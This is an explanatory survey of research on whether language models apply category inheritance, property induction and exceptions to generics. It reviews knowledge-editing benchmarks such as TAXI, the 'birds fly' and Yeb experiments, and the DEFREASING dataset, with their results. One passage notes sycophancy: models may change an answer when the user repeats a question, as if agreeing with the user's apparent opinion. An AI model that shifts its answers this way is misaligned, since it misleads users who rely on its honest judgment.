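RoBERTa may also have already known something about whales and belly buttons. To rule this out, Talmor and colleagues built another set with imaginary properties, such as being a "group-1". Accuracy was 95.0% when the model had the necessary background facts right and 7.1% when it had them all wrong. These items were harder, with more distracting statements and rules about parts and sizes as well as categories.

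The experiment covers only strict inheritance. It generates answers by the rule that if A is a kind of B, and B has a property, then A has it. Given "birds can fly" and "penguins are birds", this rule would mark "a penguin can fly" as true. The experiment is also out of date in one respect, because the instruction-tuned models of 2023 and 2024 that answered the daxable questions needed no training on the task.

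### Turning a Siamese into a dog

If a model infers from the link between whales and mammals that whales have belly buttons, changing the link should change the inference. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, a group of methods for changing a single fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) used knowledge editing to move things from one category to another.

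One of their edits is "a Siamese is a kind of dog". The editor receives only this link. The model then has to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" with "bark", "chirp", "meow" or "moo", and the correct answer is now "bark". There are 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles, and 9,168 questions about properties.

Powell and colleagues report three main measures. Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new category when asked what kind of thing a Siamese is. The other two divide the properties of the new category, P(new), according to whether the old category had them too:

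- **Consistency** is accuracy on properties in P(new) but not in P(old), such as barking.
- **Invariance** is accuracy on properties in both P(new) and P(old), such as having four legs.

Only consistency tests inheritance from the new category, because a model that ignored the edit would still know that a Siamese has four legs.

Powell and colleagues compared three ways of editing Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Fine-tuning trains the model on the new statement. ROME (rank-one model editing) makes a small, targeted change to a matrix of weights that helps the model recall facts about the subject. In-context editing starts the prompt with "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog" and changes no weights. Because it puts the category link in the prompt, as COMPS does, only the other two methods test a link in the weights.

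| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would give roughly 25% on the property questions. The unedited model scored below that on consistency because the old answer, "meow", was one of the options. After fine-tuning, the model almost always called the Siamese a dog but did no better than chance on whether it barks. ROME did better on the property questions, though its edits took hold less often. Even if all of its correct answers came from successful edits, its consistency among successful edits would be only about 55%.

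The human figures come from 19 people who answered 100 questions each. Their instructions explained that an imagined member of a category inherits the category's properties. For example, if a parrot were a fish, it would have scales. Llama 2 received no such explanation, so the comparison somewhat favours the people. The human results do show that the expected answers are clear to someone who knows the rule.

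More importantly, a low consistency score does not necessarily mean that inheritance failed. Text about Siamese cats often describes them meowing, so a model may have stored that fact directly, and the edit would not remove it. By the principle of specificity, a fact about Siamese overrides a fact about dogs, so a default reasoner could accept that a Siamese is a dog and still conclude that it meows. TAXI's answer key is based on the assumption that the meow was inherited from "cat" and should disappear when the category changes.

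If direct storage is part of the problem, consistency should be higher for things that appear less often in text. Powell and colleagues tested both common and rare members of each category, and ROME's consistency was 45% for the rare ones and 40% for the common ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the other two methods showed even smaller differences.

The birds in TAXI are the sparrow, canary, woodpecker and partridge, all of which fly, and each edit moves a thing into a general category such as "bird". Turning a Siamese cat into a penguin would be a more demanding test, because the cat should gain feathers but not flight.

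In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about other relations. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should be able to name that sibling's profession. They counted only edits that had worked and facts that the model had known beforehand, so a failure cannot come from ignorance of the sibling's profession. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL (2019) averaged 37.9% accuracy on this kind of question. On recently added facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (2023) averaged 47.8% after a ROME edit and 74.8% when the prompt supplied the new fact instead. The problem in TAXI therefore seems to be partly a general weakness of these editing methods.

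In a sample of LLaMA's errors after ROME edits, the model kept the old answer 20.5% of the time and otherwise gave no answer or an unrelated one. TAXI's multiple-choice format cannot distinguish these cases.

More recent work on editing does not necessarily handle exceptions any better. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) gives the example of changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship and expecting her husband's nationality to change too. Married couples often have different nationalities, so a shared nationality is at best a default, but the benchmark scores it as a strict rule.

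### Learning the link and the property separately

Editing leaves the old facts about a Siamese in place. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by teaching a hierarchy in which every term was new. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. If the articles contain "gruds are a type of abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answers in the test used properties that belonged to other categories, so the model could not identify the right answer by its form.

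They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on the articles and compared it with an unmodified model that had the articles in its prompt. The model with the articles in its prompt did better on inferences like the one about gruds. The hardest items concerned categories for which the articles stated only the parent category, so every property had to be inferred from that one link. These items remained very difficult even with the articles in the prompt, which helped only slightly.

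This is the purest test of inheritance in the group, and the poor result with the prompt suggests that storage in the weights is not the only obstacle. Long prompts may be another, since Lampinen and colleagues found that irrelevant material interfered more as the prompt grew. Fine-tuning results improved when they had a model write out inferences from the articles and added those to the training text, but the fine-tuned model may just be recalling a conclusion that the added text contains.

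### From robins to sparrows

Property induction extends a property from one kind to other kinds, such as from robins to sparrows. It is easy to confuse with inheritance because both depend on knowing that robins and sparrows are birds. But neither strict nor default inheritance lets a reasoner conclude from "robins can dax" that sparrows can. That conclusion is a reasonable guess, and a reasoner can be good at making such guesses without applying a statement about birds in general.

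Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, tested property induction in two stages. They used the largest versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all from 2018 or 2019. In the first stage, they fine-tuned each model to judge sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false, then tested it on properties absent from this training. The models scored 0.78 or 0.79 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. Chance on this test was 0.66.

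In the second stage, they taught the model a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", by adjusting its weights until it judged the sentence true. They then measured

G = average of log p(True | "a … can dax")

over the other birds, and again over animals that are not birds. After each trial, they reset the weights. Across 2,400 trials per model, with up to five animals in the premises, G was higher within the category than outside it. This was so even when the outsiders were the ones whose internal vectors most resembled those of the animals in the premises.

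The first stage might have created this preference, because birds share many properties and the models had just practised judging which animals have which properties. Misra and colleagues found that overlap in those properties predicted G. They therefore looked at six animals that share more properties with another category than with their own: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. A dolphin resembles fish in the training data, but the models still extended its new property more strongly to mammals. The test supports an effect of category membership beyond shared properties, but it covered only six animals.

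Dolphins are unusual mammals, but they are not exceptions in this experiment, because nothing in it states that mammals dax by default and dolphins do not. No trial required a model to withhold a category's property from one of its members.

### An invented taxonomy in ordinary training text

Misra and colleagues worked with real animals, so they could not know what information about dolphins was in the models' training text. They also trained their models on true-or-false labels, whereas a language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) instead invented a taxonomy, wrote it out as sentences, and mixed these into the ordinary text they used to continue training a partly trained model.

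The taxonomy is a tree with eight invented things at the bottom. They form four pairs, and the pairs form two groups of four things. Two properties belong to all eight things, two more to each group, and two more to each pair. Each thing therefore shares six properties with its partner, four with the other pair in its group, and two with the things in the other group.

Each sentence attributes a property to one of the eight things, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence names a category or states a category link, so a model can discover that bisder and ruper belong to the same category only from the properties they share.

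To test for induction, Sobotka and colleagues gave bisder one further property, "chubbles bragely", and never stated whether ruper has it. Each of the six things outside the pair got a different property of its own, such as "chubbles rourly". If the model generalizes along the taxonomy, "bragely" should be a more probable ending for "ruper chubbles" than the endings that belong to the other six. All the candidates use the same verb and have endings of equal length in tokens, so that neither grammar nor length favours one of them. The score is the induction advantage,

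A = log p(P | E) − (1/6) Σ log p(Cᵢ | E),

where E is ruper, P is its partner's property, and C₁ to C₆ are the properties of the other six things. Sobotka and colleagues averaged it over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which did not appear in training. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 0.7 means that P is about twice as probable as a typical C.

The experiments used two families of models with public training data. Pythia (2023) ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 (2024) had versions with 1 billion and 7 billion. Most runs started from a version saved about a third of the way through Pythia's training, or somewhat over 40% of the way through OLMo 2's. Training then continued for 10,000 steps. Each of the first 5,000 steps used 28 stretches of text from the usual sources and four that described the taxonomy, with those four making up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.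 Most of the experiments used three sets of invented words, but those that put new facts in the prompt used five.

### What the models learned from it

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, three probabilities rose during training and then separated. The highest was for facts in the training text, such as bisder chubbling bragely. The probability that ruper does the same came next, and the probability that ruper has one of the outsiders' properties was lowest. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the two probabilities for ruper became equal, so the shared properties must have led the models to treat ruper like bisder.

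After the models were trained on text about the taxonomy, things with more properties in common had more similar internal vectors. A standard clustering method recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's vectors and recovered it almost perfectly from Pythia 160M's. It did not find the tree before that training.

This resembles what Hinton's network did in 1981, when a new property carried over to things with similar patterns of activity. The experiment shows that training on next-word prediction can produce such patterns, but not that the model uses category membership separately from similarity. In this taxonomy, belonging to a category means only sharing properties. It has no equivalent of the dolphin, which resembles one category but belongs to another, so the experiment cannot repeat the most informative comparison from 2022.

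It also doesn't test inheritance, because every shared property appears in training for each thing that has it, so the model never has to infer one from the category. Sobotka and colleagues note that a label such as "is an animal" could be added as another shared property. That would supply a category link, but a test of inheritance would also need a sentence about the category itself, such as "animals chubble bragely", followed by a question about one of its members.

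When the taxonomy disappeared from the training text after step 5,000, both the facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps. The taxonomy had also appeared in every batch, and real text rarely repeats a set of facts that often. With batches 32 times as large, in which the taxonomy was only about 0.1% of the tokens, Pythia 160M learned more slowly but still ranked the three probabilities in the same order.

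The induction advantage was usually larger when the further training started from a later point in the model's original training, even though the taxonomy and the number of further steps were the same.

Larger models generalized less strongly. Pythia 2.8B showed a weaker effect than Pythia 70M, and OLMo 2 7B a weaker effect than the 1B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorize each fact quickly and so gains less from grouping things, while a small one learns more efficiently by storing what a pair has in common. The same efficiency made inheritance attractive for semantic networks. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorize the facts faster and showed less induction in the first 1,000 steps, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

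The finding is limited to a fixed amount of text about eight things. The models also differed in learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, because each kept the rate from its original training. The finding does not show that large models in general are worse at induction, since developers normally train larger models on more text.

### When the prompt contradicts the trained taxonomy

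Sobotka and colleagues next trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on only the shared properties and put the new ones in the prompt. When the prompt included the fact that bisder chubbles bragely, the models favoured that property for ruper over the outsiders' properties. So a grouping stored in the weights can guide inferences about a property that appears only in the prompt, much as stored knowledge about birds did with "daxable".

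They then made the prompt conflict with the weights. Thousands of training steps had grouped one thing, E1, more closely with E2 than with E3. The prompt listed properties that grouped E1 with E3 instead, and gave E1 a new property. With more repetitions of the list, the prompt overrode the trained grouping, and the models came to extend the new property more strongly to E3 than to E2.

Replacing one taxonomy with another by further training worked less well. When Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B learned a second taxonomy that regrouped the same names, they gradually lost the first, but their induction under the second was weaker than in models that had never learned the first. In these experiments and in those of Cohen and colleagues with LLaMA, models applied new information more easily when it was in the prompt than when it was trained into their weights.

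Overriding a taxonomy differs from handling an exception, because the prompt about E1 and E3 replaces the whole grouping, while a penguin is still a bird and lacks only flight. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies, unlike real ones, have no exceptions. They expect a less regular taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, but have not tested this. An exception could be harder for a model to handle than mere irregularity, for the same reason that penguins are difficult for a network like Hinton's.

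### Airplanes with broken engines

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) did include exceptions in *LECAT*. They tested whether models extend a property such as being fast from airplanes to red airplanes, but not to airplanes with broken engines. The property is inherited downwards, and the category link is in the phrase itself, as it was with uncomfortable handmade sofas. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 3 (2025) models with 7 and 32 billion.

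Mun and colleagues tested 199 pairs of a category and a property. For each pair, they compared the log-probability of the property word with that of the model's most probable next word. A smaller gap means a stronger association. The gap should be about the same for red airplanes as for airplanes in general, and larger for airplanes with broken engines.

Models of every size adjusted poorly to contexts that weaken or contradict the property. They did better on the comparison between airplanes and red airplanes, where the pass rate rose from 71.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 95.5% in two of the larger ones. However, a model passes this test if it associates "fast" with airplanes about as strongly as with red airplanes, or more strongly. A model that did not extend the property to red airplanes at all would also pass, so the 95.5% pass rate is not evidence of inheritance.

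Mun and colleagues also trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple stories containing two invented categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, who are fast. They varied whether the stories repeated the bare generic, described individual members, described exceptions, or gave a reason why the property held or failed. Repeating the generic made the model less able to adapt to context, while a mixture of all four types made it more able to. A model may therefore need to read about poor valins, rich valins and the reasons for the difference before it can tell when the default applies.

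## Whether models revise a generalization or an inference after an exception

LECAT used examples such as airplanes with broken engines to test whether a model attributes a property less strongly to exceptional members of a category. An exception might also affect conclusions about the category's other members. Someone who learns that penguins do not fly could give up the generalization "birds fly", the inference that some other bird flies, or both.

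On learning that penguins are birds that do not fly, a strict reasoner has to give up "all birds fly" and every conclusion that rested on it, including that robins fly, while a default reasoner gives up only the conclusion that penguins fly. The table gives both reasoners' answers just after they learn this.

| Question | Strict logic, starting from "all birds fly" | Default inheritance, starting from "birds fly" |
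|---|---|---|
| Is the generalization still acceptable? | No | Yes |
| Does a robin fly? | Nothing follows | Yes |
| Does a bird of unknown kind fly? | Nothing follows | Yes, until it turns out to be a penguin |
| Does a penguin fly? | No | No |

### "All ducks lay eggs"

People do not always distinguish a generic statement from the same statement with "all". "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only mature, fertile females lay them, but "all ducks lay eggs" is false. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked adults to agree or disagree with such sentences and found that they often accepted the version with "all". Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralization effect. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues had found a similar result in an earlier experiment, reported in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, where nearly everyone accepted the generics and fewer people accepted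 the universal versions.

In the 2011 study, people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about 50% of trials. They still accepted it on almost 20% when they had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs (rates reported in Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024, *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*).

The difference suggests that many people accepted the sentence because they had not thought of male ducks, but this can't explain the remaining 20%. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* also rules out the charitable explanations that participants took "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or only females. The effect persisted even when participants saw a correct alternative, such as "some ducks do not lay eggs". Leslie and colleagues think that generics express a basic, default way of generalizing, and that people sometimes fall back on it when they read "all".

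Putting "all" in a test question doesn't guarantee that a reader will apply strict inheritance. Someone who accepts both "all ducks lay eggs" and "male ducks do not lay eggs" has contradicted themselves under strict logic, but not if they took "all ducks" as loosely as "ducks". The same may be true of a model that learned from people's writing.

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the effect in models that fill in missing words. They put a blank before a generic, as in "___ ducks lay eggs", and examined which quantifiers the models ranked highly. The models overgeneralized, especially for properties that most members of a kind have. Adding outside knowledge to the models reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

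Allaway and colleagues object that this measure counted "some" as evidence of overgeneralization. "Some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that supplies "some" is not wrong. The objection seems right, so the 2022 figures may overstate the effect.

### Generating the exceptions

To test models on a larger scale, Allaway and colleagues needed exceptions to thousands of generics. They had a language model write them. The generator was text-davinci-001, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and the prompts for "birds can fly" included these:

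- "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:"
- "Generally, birds can fly. However, sometimes birds cannot fly. For example when they:"

Prompts worded with "some" tend to produce subkinds, such as penguins and ostriches, while prompts worded with "sometimes" produce circumstances, such as having a broken wing. Another prompt, for types of birds that can fly, produced supporting examples. A program turned the lists into sentences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo removed those it classified as false. In a sample of 500 sentences that people also judged, 89% of the sentences the model classified as true were true, and it identified 79% of the false ones.

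The result was 369,835 sentences for 16,655 generics, about 15,000 of which concern animals. The sentences include 139,018 supporting examples and 230,817 exceptions, but only 44,724 of the exceptions name members of a category that lack its property, as penguins lack flight.

The others come from a broader use of the word "exception", which depends on the word a speaker stresses. A parent might say "*birds* can fly" to correct a child who claims that squirrels can. This means that birds, as opposed to other animals, can fly, so bats are an exception. Stressing the property works similarly. If someone says that elephants eat *trees*, the grasses they also eat are an exception. Neither bats nor grasses are exceptions in the sense that matters for inheritance, and Allaway and colleagues tested reasoning only with exceptions of the penguin type. People who checked a sample of these found about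 94% valid.

### Accepting "all" alongside an exception

Allaway and colleagues tested whether four models overgeneralize: text-davinci-003 (a later version of GPT-3, from 2022), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B Chat (all from 2023 except the first). They gave each model the phrase "[blank] birds can fly" and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill the blank. They counted a response as overgeneralization if the five included "all" or "every". A second version of the prompt first stated the generic and an exception: "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly." They used 10,488 generics about animals, with up to three exceptions each.

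The share of generics with "all" or "every" ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding an exception substantially reduced this share for GPT-4 but increased it for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In people, a reminder about male ducks reduces it.

Vocabulary may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4 often offered longer phrases that allow for the exception, such as "only mature" or "only female". It produced 1,505 different phrases of more than one word, compared with 617 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 629 for Llama 2. The measure is also rather harsh, because a model has to give five answers and fails even if "all" comes last. Allaway and colleagues wanted the five answers to stand in for the varied responses of several people, but a person who rejects "all ducks lay eggs" might still list "all" if asked for five quantifiers.

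Their other test is closer to the human experiments. For 1,000 of the generics, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, in separate prompts, whether the universal version was true and whether an exception was true. The GPT models rejected the universal and accepted the exception for 71% of the generics. For about 2%, they did the reverse, possibly because they lacked information about the exception. These cases were about 7.5% of the universals the GPT models accepted, which implies that the models accepted both the universal and its exception for roughly a quarter of the generics.

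That quarter is the clearest evidence that these models overgeneralize, because a lack of information about the exception cannot explain it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already labeled the exceptions true when it filtered them, so it was unlikely to reject many. The proportion is between the human rates of 50% and 20%, but those rates are for ducks laying eggs, and the models answered questions about a wide range of animals.

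Llama 2's results are hard to interpret because it rejected both the universal and the exception for 40% of the generics, and another 19% of its responses were neither yes nor no.

A third format used the question "Can all birds fly?", with or without "Penguins cannot fly" before it. The exception made GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to accept the universal claim, whereas in the fill-in-the-blank format the same exceptions had made it more likely to supply one. Either result alone would therefore be a poor guide to how this model treats exceptions.

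### Whether a Yeb has horns

For the inference about a particular member of the category, Allaway and colleagues took their inspiration from two of Lifschitz's benchmark problems. They gave a model a generic, a category link and a conclusion:

- **Premises:** Sheep have horns. A Yeb is a sheep.
- **Conclusion:** Therefore, a Yeb has horns.
- **Question:** Does the conclusion logically follow from the premises? (yes/no)

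The prompt contained both the property and the category link. Half of the questions had a longer chain, in which a Yeb is a bighorn sheep and a bighorn sheep is a sheep. Half used the opposite conclusion, that a Yeb does not have horns. Each question also had a version that added an exception to the premises, "Sheep that have their horns removed for safety reasons do not have horns", and a statement that such sheep are sheep.

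Allaway and colleagues used 1,000 generics about animals to make 4,000 questions without exceptions and 4,000 with them. They compared text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and left out Llama 2 because it answered "no" to 91.5% of the questions. The table shows how often each model answered that the conclusion follows, combining the shorter and longer chains.

| Model | "A Yeb has horns", no exception | "A Yeb has horns", with exception | "A Yeb does not have horns", no exception | "A Yeb does not have horns", with exception |
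|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 94.4% | 16.4% | 3.2% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% | 0.1% | 3.7% |

Without an exception, all three models attributed the property to the Yeb. The exception changed this drastically for the two older models and less for GPT-4.

Under default inheritance, the answer should stay "yes" after the exception. The premises do not include anyone removing the Yeb's horns, so it should still inherit them. The answer should also stay "yes" if the generic means "all sheep have horns", because a Yeb is a sheep whether or not some sheep lack horns. If "logically follow" is read strictly and the generic allows exceptions, the conclusion never follows, and the answer should be "no" both times. None of these readings, applied consistently, changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

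However, a model might interpret "sheep have horns" as a claim about all sheep until the prompt mentions one without horns, and then as a generalization that allows exceptions and so doesn't guarantee the conclusion. That would be a reasonable correction, since the question is about what logically follows. GPT-4's answers fit this explanation, because it almost never accepted the opposite conclusion either.

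The explanation does not account for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. When the premises included an exception, the model answered 58.2% of the time that "a Yeb does not have horns" logically follows, and text-davinci-003 did so 44.7% of the time. This answer is wrong on any of the readings above, because a fact about dehorned sheep does not imply that a Yeb is one of them.

Allaway and colleagues offer a defence based on how people converse. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant, so if someone mentions dehorned sheep just before asking about a Yeb, a listener may suspect that the Yeb is a dehorned sheep. Studies by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier found that which exceptions people hear about, and how many, also influence whether they extend a property to a new case. Allaway and colleagues suggest that some models may have picked up this habit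 from human text.

This is the basis for their claim that models depart from logic in ways similar to people. The evidence is better for overgeneralization to "all" than for inheritance. The GPT models accepted universals that were incompatible with exceptions they also accepted, much as people do with ducks. For inheritance, the claim rests on a general resemblance. Nobody asked people the questions about Yebs, and even if people tend to be cautious after hearing of an exception, they may not go as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

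Some of the errors may be unrelated to exceptions. Allaway and colleagues checked whether the models understood "logically follow" by asking them simple questions with "all" and "some". GPT-4 got 93.2% right, text-davinci-003 86.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.0%. The models rank in the same order on positive conclusions with an exception, so general logical skill may account for part of the difference between them.

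The experiment also has no questions in which the Yeb is a dehorned sheep, so it can show that a model gives up an inference it should have kept, but not whether the model gives one up when it should. A later dataset, DEFREASING, builds on these exceptions and tests more directly how new evidence changes an inherited conclusion.

### Asking again whether birds fly

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, asked about the generalization instead. They tested seven open-weight models from 2023: Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Zephyr 7B, WizardLM 13B, Starling 7B and OpenHermes 2.5.

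Each test was a short conversation. The user asked whether a statement such as "Birds fly" is true, and the answer was "yes". The user then added an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant fact ("Hoes can be used to cut grass"), and asked the same question again. Leidinger and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer.

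The test used two sets of generics. The commonsense set came from *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway and others, 2023), a collection of about 650 generics and 19,000 examples and exceptions. Each model was tested only on generics it had accepted when asked about them alone, which left between 1,245 and 2,244 pairs of a generic and an added fact. The abstract set had 260 pairs, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P". A model has no prior knowledge of property P, so its initial "yes" came from the prompt.

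Agreement therefore started at 100% in both sets and could only fall. After an exception, it fell significantly for every model in both sets. In the abstract set, it fell to zero for Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM.

Leidinger and colleagues describe the fall in agreement with the generic as consistent with human non-monotonic reasoning. But they also write that people keep "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, and that a reasoner using classical logic would reject it. By that standard, the models responded as a classical reasoner would. Their response is non-monotonic only in the minimal sense that added information removed an answer. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) also call the result human-like in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, but a default reasoner should have kept the generic.

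Doubting a generalization because of an exception is more defensible in the abstract set. Someone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has some reason to doubt that birds have it. "Penguins don't fly" is less informative, because a model that accepts "birds fly" has presumably learned about penguins already.

The 2023 collection used "exception" broadly, so that "elephants are found in the wild" could count as an exception to "elephants are found in zoos". A model has no reason to change its answer after such a sentence, so results for the commonsense set may mix these cases with genuine exceptions.

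### Supporting and irrelevant facts

Supporting examples significantly reduced agreement for all seven models, although they should never reduce it. In the abstract set, agreement stayed above 90% only for Mistral, OpenHermes and WizardLM after a supporting example such as "eagles have property P". Mixtral's agreement fell below 10%.

Irrelevant facts often lowered agreement more. In the commonsense set, agreement fell below 50% for Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Zephyr. In the abstract set, it fell below 20% for every model except Mistral and OpenHermes. OpenHermes stayed above 85% in both sets. Leidinger and colleagues mention its additional training on computer code as a possible reason, but one model is not enough to test that idea.

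Mixtral's agreement in the abstract set was zero after an exception, but it was also under 10% after a supporting example and under 20% after an irrelevant fact. It apparently answered "no" after almost any added sentence, so these results don't show how it handles exceptions. OpenHermes rejected abstract generics after an exception and kept them otherwise, so the content of the added sentence did affect its answers.

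Leidinger and colleagues also tested commonsense generics that a model had initially rejected. Agreement rose after supporting examples, but it also rose after exceptions and irrelevant facts, particularly for Llama 2 and WizardLM. So an added sentence could change these models' answers from "no" to "yes" as well as from "yes" to "no", even when it didn't support the new answer.

### A changed answer and a changed belief

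A model may change its answer because the question was repeated. In ordinary conversation, asking the same thing twice suggests that the first answer was wrong, and researchers have found that language models often agree with a user's apparent opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. A model could therefore change its answer even if what it would otherwise say about birds stayed the same.

Leidinger and colleagues ran a version that helps test whether repeating the question causes the drop in agreement. They removed the first question and answer and put the added fact before the question in a single prompt. Agreement still fell after exceptions for most models, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. But the format made a large difference for some models. Irrelevant facts reduced Starling's agreement with abstract generics to below 20% in the conversation, but its answers appeared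 consistent in the single prompt. OpenHermes stopped agreeing with abstract generics after an exception in the conversation but not in the single prompt.

A third version prompted the models to think step by step. Agreement still fell significantly in nearly every case. In the commonsense set, however, it fell further after exceptions than after other facts for Mistral, Mixtral, OpenHermes and Starling. The main experiment classified a response by whether it began with "yes" or "no". If the step-by-step version used the same rule, it would have missed agreement in any response that began with reasoning.

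It seems fair to say that a model has revised a belief about birds if its new answer depends on what it learned and stays the same when someone rephrases the question. By this standard, most of the changes in the experiment are not evidence of revised beliefs. At a minimum, the model's agreement with "birds fly" has to fall clearly further after an exception than after an irrelevant sentence in the same position. This larger drop would show that the exception had an effect, but the model could still be wrong to lower its agreement, since "birds fly" remains true.

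Allaway and colleagues included no irrelevant sentences in their questions about Yebs, so some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 88.5% to 11.6% may have come from adding premises of any kind. The frequent conclusion that a Yeb lacks horns suggests that the content of the exception mattered. A control with an irrelevant fact, such as one about lions, would show how much it mattered.

### Newer models

Researchers do not seem to have rerun either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, though some later work is related. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tests whether ten models turn limited findings into generics when summarizing a text, and *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests default inferences.

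Abassy and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on why models accept generics. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash from 2026. They studied judgments that an exception might affect, although they did not add exceptions to the prompts. Each model rated how acceptable a generic was on a scale from −3 to +3. It also rated the property's prevalence (how likely a member of the kind is to have it) and its cue validity (how strongly the property indicates that something belongs to the kind).

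For people, an earlier study had found that acceptability followed the formula

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C),

where P is prevalence from 0 to 100 and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. The models' ratings followed a similar pattern, though less clearly.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much an exception should matter. Suppose flying has a cue validity of 1 for birds, and hearing about penguins lowers someone's estimate of its prevalence from 95 to 90. Acceptability then falls from 2.20 to 2.05, which is still strong acceptance. A model that judged generics this way would have little reason to reject "birds fly" because of penguins.

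However, the models' ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement to be true. When Abassy and colleagues asked six of the smaller models to explain their ratings, common reasons given for rejecting a generic were that it was inaccurate or that it applied to too many members. Rejecting a generic for the second reason comes close to treating it as a universal. If a mention of penguins prompts the same objection, that could explain why some models gave up "birds fly", but nobody has tested this by adding exceptions and measuring how those ratings change.

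## DEFREASING: how new evidence changes an inherited conclusion

The experiments with Yebs and "birds fly" recorded whether a model's answer changed between yes and no. New evidence can also make someone more or less sure of a conclusion without changing their answer. *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) introduces a dataset to test this for inherited properties. A typical question gives a model two premises, "cats sleep in trees" and "a Wumox is a cat", and the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees. It then adds new evidence and asks whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely, or unaffected.

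*Thinking like a skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced questions of this type for everyday inferences. The answers can depend heavily on common sense. For instance, the claim that Rob missed the bus is more doubtful if he rides a bike to work than if he rides a tricycle, but only because adults rarely ride tricycles. DEFREASING is limited to inheritance, where the premises supply most of the information needed to answer. It has 94,671 questions based on 8,726 generics about animals from the collection of exceptions that Allaway and colleagues generated.

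### Five kinds of evidence

The premises in this table are always that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting subkind | Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | More likely |
| Different animal with the property | Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | More likely |
| Exception | Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | Less likely |
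| Different animal without the property | Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | No impact |
| Another property | Cats sleep in beds. | No impact |

Allaway and McKeown count the koalas as support because Daniel Osherson and colleagues found in 1990 that people consider an argument stronger when its evidence is more diverse. For the dogs, they needed animals known to lack a property, which they took from an extended version of the property norms used in COMPS. This worked for only 200 of the generics.

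In the examples above, the Wumox inherits the property from cats in one step. Two-step questions also use supporting subkinds and exceptions, but in these the Wumox belongs to the subkind. In one example, cats sleep in trees, leopards are cats and a Wumox is a leopard. The added evidence is that leopards sleep in trees, so the Wumox can inherit the property directly from leopards. In another, the Wumox is a cheetah, and the added evidence is that cheetahs do not sleep in trees.

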